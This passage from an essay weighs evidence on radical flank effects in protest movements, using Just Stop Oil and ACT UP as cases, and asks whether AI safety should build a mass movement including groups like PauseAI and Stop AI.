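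Other experiments are less encouraging. In earlier work with Chloe Kovacheff, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Willer and Feinberg found across six experiments that extreme protest reduced people's identification with the cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with fake newspaper articles. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British campaign about university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking it mainly reduced support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest could put people off the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement.

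### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, which opposed new oil and gas licences, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so they had YouGov survey 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to rise most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most.

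The protests can explain only part of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with a 0.09-point gain in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point average increase in support.

The protests may not have caused even that third. A United Nations climate conference was under way at the time, and anyone who followed the news closely would have heard more about climate campaigners of every kind. Social Change Lab replies that climate news in general might also be expected to raise support for climate policies, yet greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for them. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the protests won Friends of the Earth some goodwill without winning support for the policies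 it wanted.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent". They found no sign that Just Stop Oil had turned the public against climate policy. But in a small survey in July 2023, not claimed to be nationally representative, only 17 of 250 people could describe the group's demand reasonably accurately.

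### Popularity is not independence

A moderate group can become more popular and still give up its aims. The moderate group in the experiments was only a description a few paragraphs long, so the experiments could not test whether a group would drop a demand under pressure. The survey measured people's opinions of Friends of the Earth, not whether the organisation had changed.

Haines's evidence may even count against the idea that radicals protect moderates from capture. He treated outside money as help for the moderates, but it is the same kind of money that, according to Jenkins and Eckert, channelled the movement towards professional groups. A foundation alarmed by militants may give a moderate group a large grant, and the group will then have more to lose by displeasing it.

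Radicals could protect the moderates' aims more directly by objecting in public when insiders concede too much. This would work only if they knew what the insiders had agreed to and other people listened. Just Stop Oil was poorly placed to do this because so few people knew what it wanted.

Opponents can also use the radicals against the moderates. Grant Shapps, a Conservative minister, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour opposed new licences too. Labour kept its policy and won the 2024 election. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil said it would end its disruptive protests because it had achieved its demand. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign. Politicians also cited the group to justify harsher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists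 to between four and five years in prison.

### AIDS treatment activism

American AIDS activists combined protest and negotiation more successfully than almost any other group, but doing so divided them. The sociologist Steven Epstein told their history in *Impure Science* (1996). The activist group ACT UP, founded in New York in 1987, made decisions at open weekly meetings. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Police arrested about 180 protesters.

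Members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee taught themselves virology, immunology and the statistics of drug trials. Few had scientific training. Mark Harrington, who became one of its most influential members, had worked as a scriptwriter.

The activists' best arguments drew on what they knew as patients or patients' friends. Researchers preferred trials in which nobody took any other medicine, because the results were easier to interpret. The activists pointed out that dying people would lie about their medicines to get into such a trial, or share pills to avoid getting only the placebo, so strict rules could make the data less reliable. They also argued that results from unusually "clean" patients might not apply to anyone else. Some of the trials' own statisticians agreed.

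By 1990 the government's main network of AIDS trials had opened its meetings and given patients' representatives places on its committees. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients, and officials accepted a "parallel track", which let people who could not join a trial receive a promising drug while testing continued. Selznick's theory helps explain why the activists got real influence rather than a share of the blame. They could embarrass officials, and researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and take their pills.

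The activists who had learned the science then spent more and more time with scientists. Other members, including many women and people of colour, complained that these activists neglected their concerns and had grown too close to the researchers. In 1991 some proposed a six-month halt to meetings with government officials, which others thought would cost lives. In January 1992 many of the committee's leading members left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which chose its own members. They no longer had to persuade opponents at ACT UP's meetings. ACT UP kept protesting but had lost much of its expertise.

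TAG does not seem to have been captured. Within months it published a severe critique of how the National Institutes of Health organised AIDS research, which helped persuade Congress to reorganise that research in 1993. TAG later changed its mind about faster drug approval, the movement's central demand. In 1993 Concorde, a European trial with 1,749 participants, reported that starting the drug AZT before symptoms appeared did not help people live longer, although it raised their counts of an important immune cell. The FDA had begun to approve drugs based on such counts. In 1994 TAG urged it not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, without a much larger trial. Other activists were furious because they thought patients could not wait.

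By most tests this was learning, because TAG had new evidence, stated its reasons publicly, and took a position that was bad for the manufacturer. The change would probably have been much harder inside ACT UP, which many people had joined to get drugs approved faster. TAG may still have been wrong about saquinavir, and a larger membership might have been right to insist on speed. The FDA approved the drug in December 1995. The first version was poorly absorbed, but combinations that included drugs of its type transformed treatment soon afterwards.

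### Should AI safety build a popular movement?

AI safety has mostly relied on insiders. In September 2025 Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field should stay away from mass politics. Arguments about losing control of AI have not drawn crowds, so he expects a movement to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those concerns are more popular, and he expects them to gradually take over the movement.

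He also thinks that useful policies change too quickly for a movement to follow. A campaign to pause AI at the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would already have been out of date. Members who marched for a particular demand might see any revision as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no such figure.

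Finally, Leicht fears for the experts' reputation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly, in his view, because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety donors had paid to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. He accepts that radical groups can help moderates who are clearly separate from them, but doubts that AI safety groups with the same funders would look separate.

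Leicht calls the takeover by other concerns "movement capture", but Francis used the term differently. If most of a movement's members care more about jobs than extinction and change its priorities, they have arguably made it more democratic, though the founders would still have lost the organisation they wanted. Leicht's point about donors is harder to answer, because recruiting members with money from a few foundations would not make the field independent of those foundations.

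In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued the opposite. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies would shape the result. Customers, workers, investors and voters can deprive a company of money or power, which a researcher with a persuasive paper usually can't do.

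The article also argues that a small community needs outsiders to correct it. People who have lost work to AI, or whose faces appear in fake pornography, know about harms that few AI safety researchers have experienced. Some insiders agree that people in the field can't judge it accurately. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

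In a 2025 survey by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Transformer argues that this is a reason to join a coalition, since the issue may not reach legislators otherwise. But the low ranking is equally a reason to expect a coalition to drop extinction first when it has to compromise. A coalition seems safest where one law would serve several concerns, as a duty to report serious incidents might. It would be less useful for achieving a pause, which could require years of support from people who had joined for other reasons.

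Even supporters of a mass movement on AI acknowledge obstacles to building one. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab called for a campaign linking Hollywood strikes, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and existential risk, but conceded that most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Cathy Rogers, who works with the group, told Transformer that climate campaigners could use very different tactics because they agreed on the goal of limiting warming. AI campaigners have no such common goal.

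Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images. Other interests would find it harder to divert a group like that. But if every group had a narrow cause, few would object when a developer abandoned a promise about catastrophic risk.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI until it can be made safe. It lobbies politicians and holds protests, but does not allow members to break the law. Felix De Simone, an organiser at its American branch, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposals. This condition partly answers Leicht's worry about other grievances, because newcomers have to accept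 the demand for a halt whatever their reasons, but it would also make the demand harder to change.

Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and has used civil disobedience, including blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a person described as a senior member of Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

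Neither group has a mass following. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that its protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi found one PauseAI protest so small and brief that in 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices instead. In March 2026 he organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. If 200 people each paid $50 a year, they would raise $10,000, far less than one salary. PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of denying it funding in order to protect Anthropic, but it would need many thousands of members before subscriptions could replace a major donor.

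One demand at the March protest, that companies commit to pausing if all the others did, was fairly moderate. Judging by the experiments, lawful protests for a pause should do little to make other AI safety groups more popular. Stop AI's tactics might do more, but they also give opponents more to use against the whole field.

The risk became clearer on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". An open group can't vet everybody who posts on its server, and those messages were enough for news reports to link him to PauseAI. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better option than attacking executives, and notes that decades of climate activism have led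 to little violence of this kind. That seems plausible, but the history of climate activism is weak evidence about AI activism.

Moderate groups have tried to keep their distance. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. (He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.)

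### Keeping outsiders informed and leaders free to learn

A large paying membership would address the field's reliance on Coefficient Giving and Anthropic's staff better than a radical flank would. It might also reduce insularity, since newcomers would bring different experience, but it would probably increase rigidity. If good evidence emerged that a pause would let less careful developers take the lead, PauseAI's leaders would have to tell members that the demand in the group's name was a mistake. A policy institute with one major donor could change its view much faster, whether or not it had a good reason.

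A group could limit this problem by asking members to vote on its purpose and on what evidence would change its main demand, while leaving staff to choose which bills to support. If leaders later changed the demand, they could point to a condition members had already accepted. This would not satisfy everyone, and members might set conditions that no evidence could meet, but outsiders could at least see that the conditions were impossible to meet.

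Radical groups are better suited to preventing co-optation, because they can refuse a bargain that insiders are tempted to accept. To do this, they need different donors from the insiders and enough information to judge the bargain. ACT UP's protesters could learn what was happening in trial committees because other ACT UP members sat on those committees. Protesters outside Anthropic's office have no colleagues among the evaluators inside, so they depend on what METR publishes, some of which Anthropic can redact.
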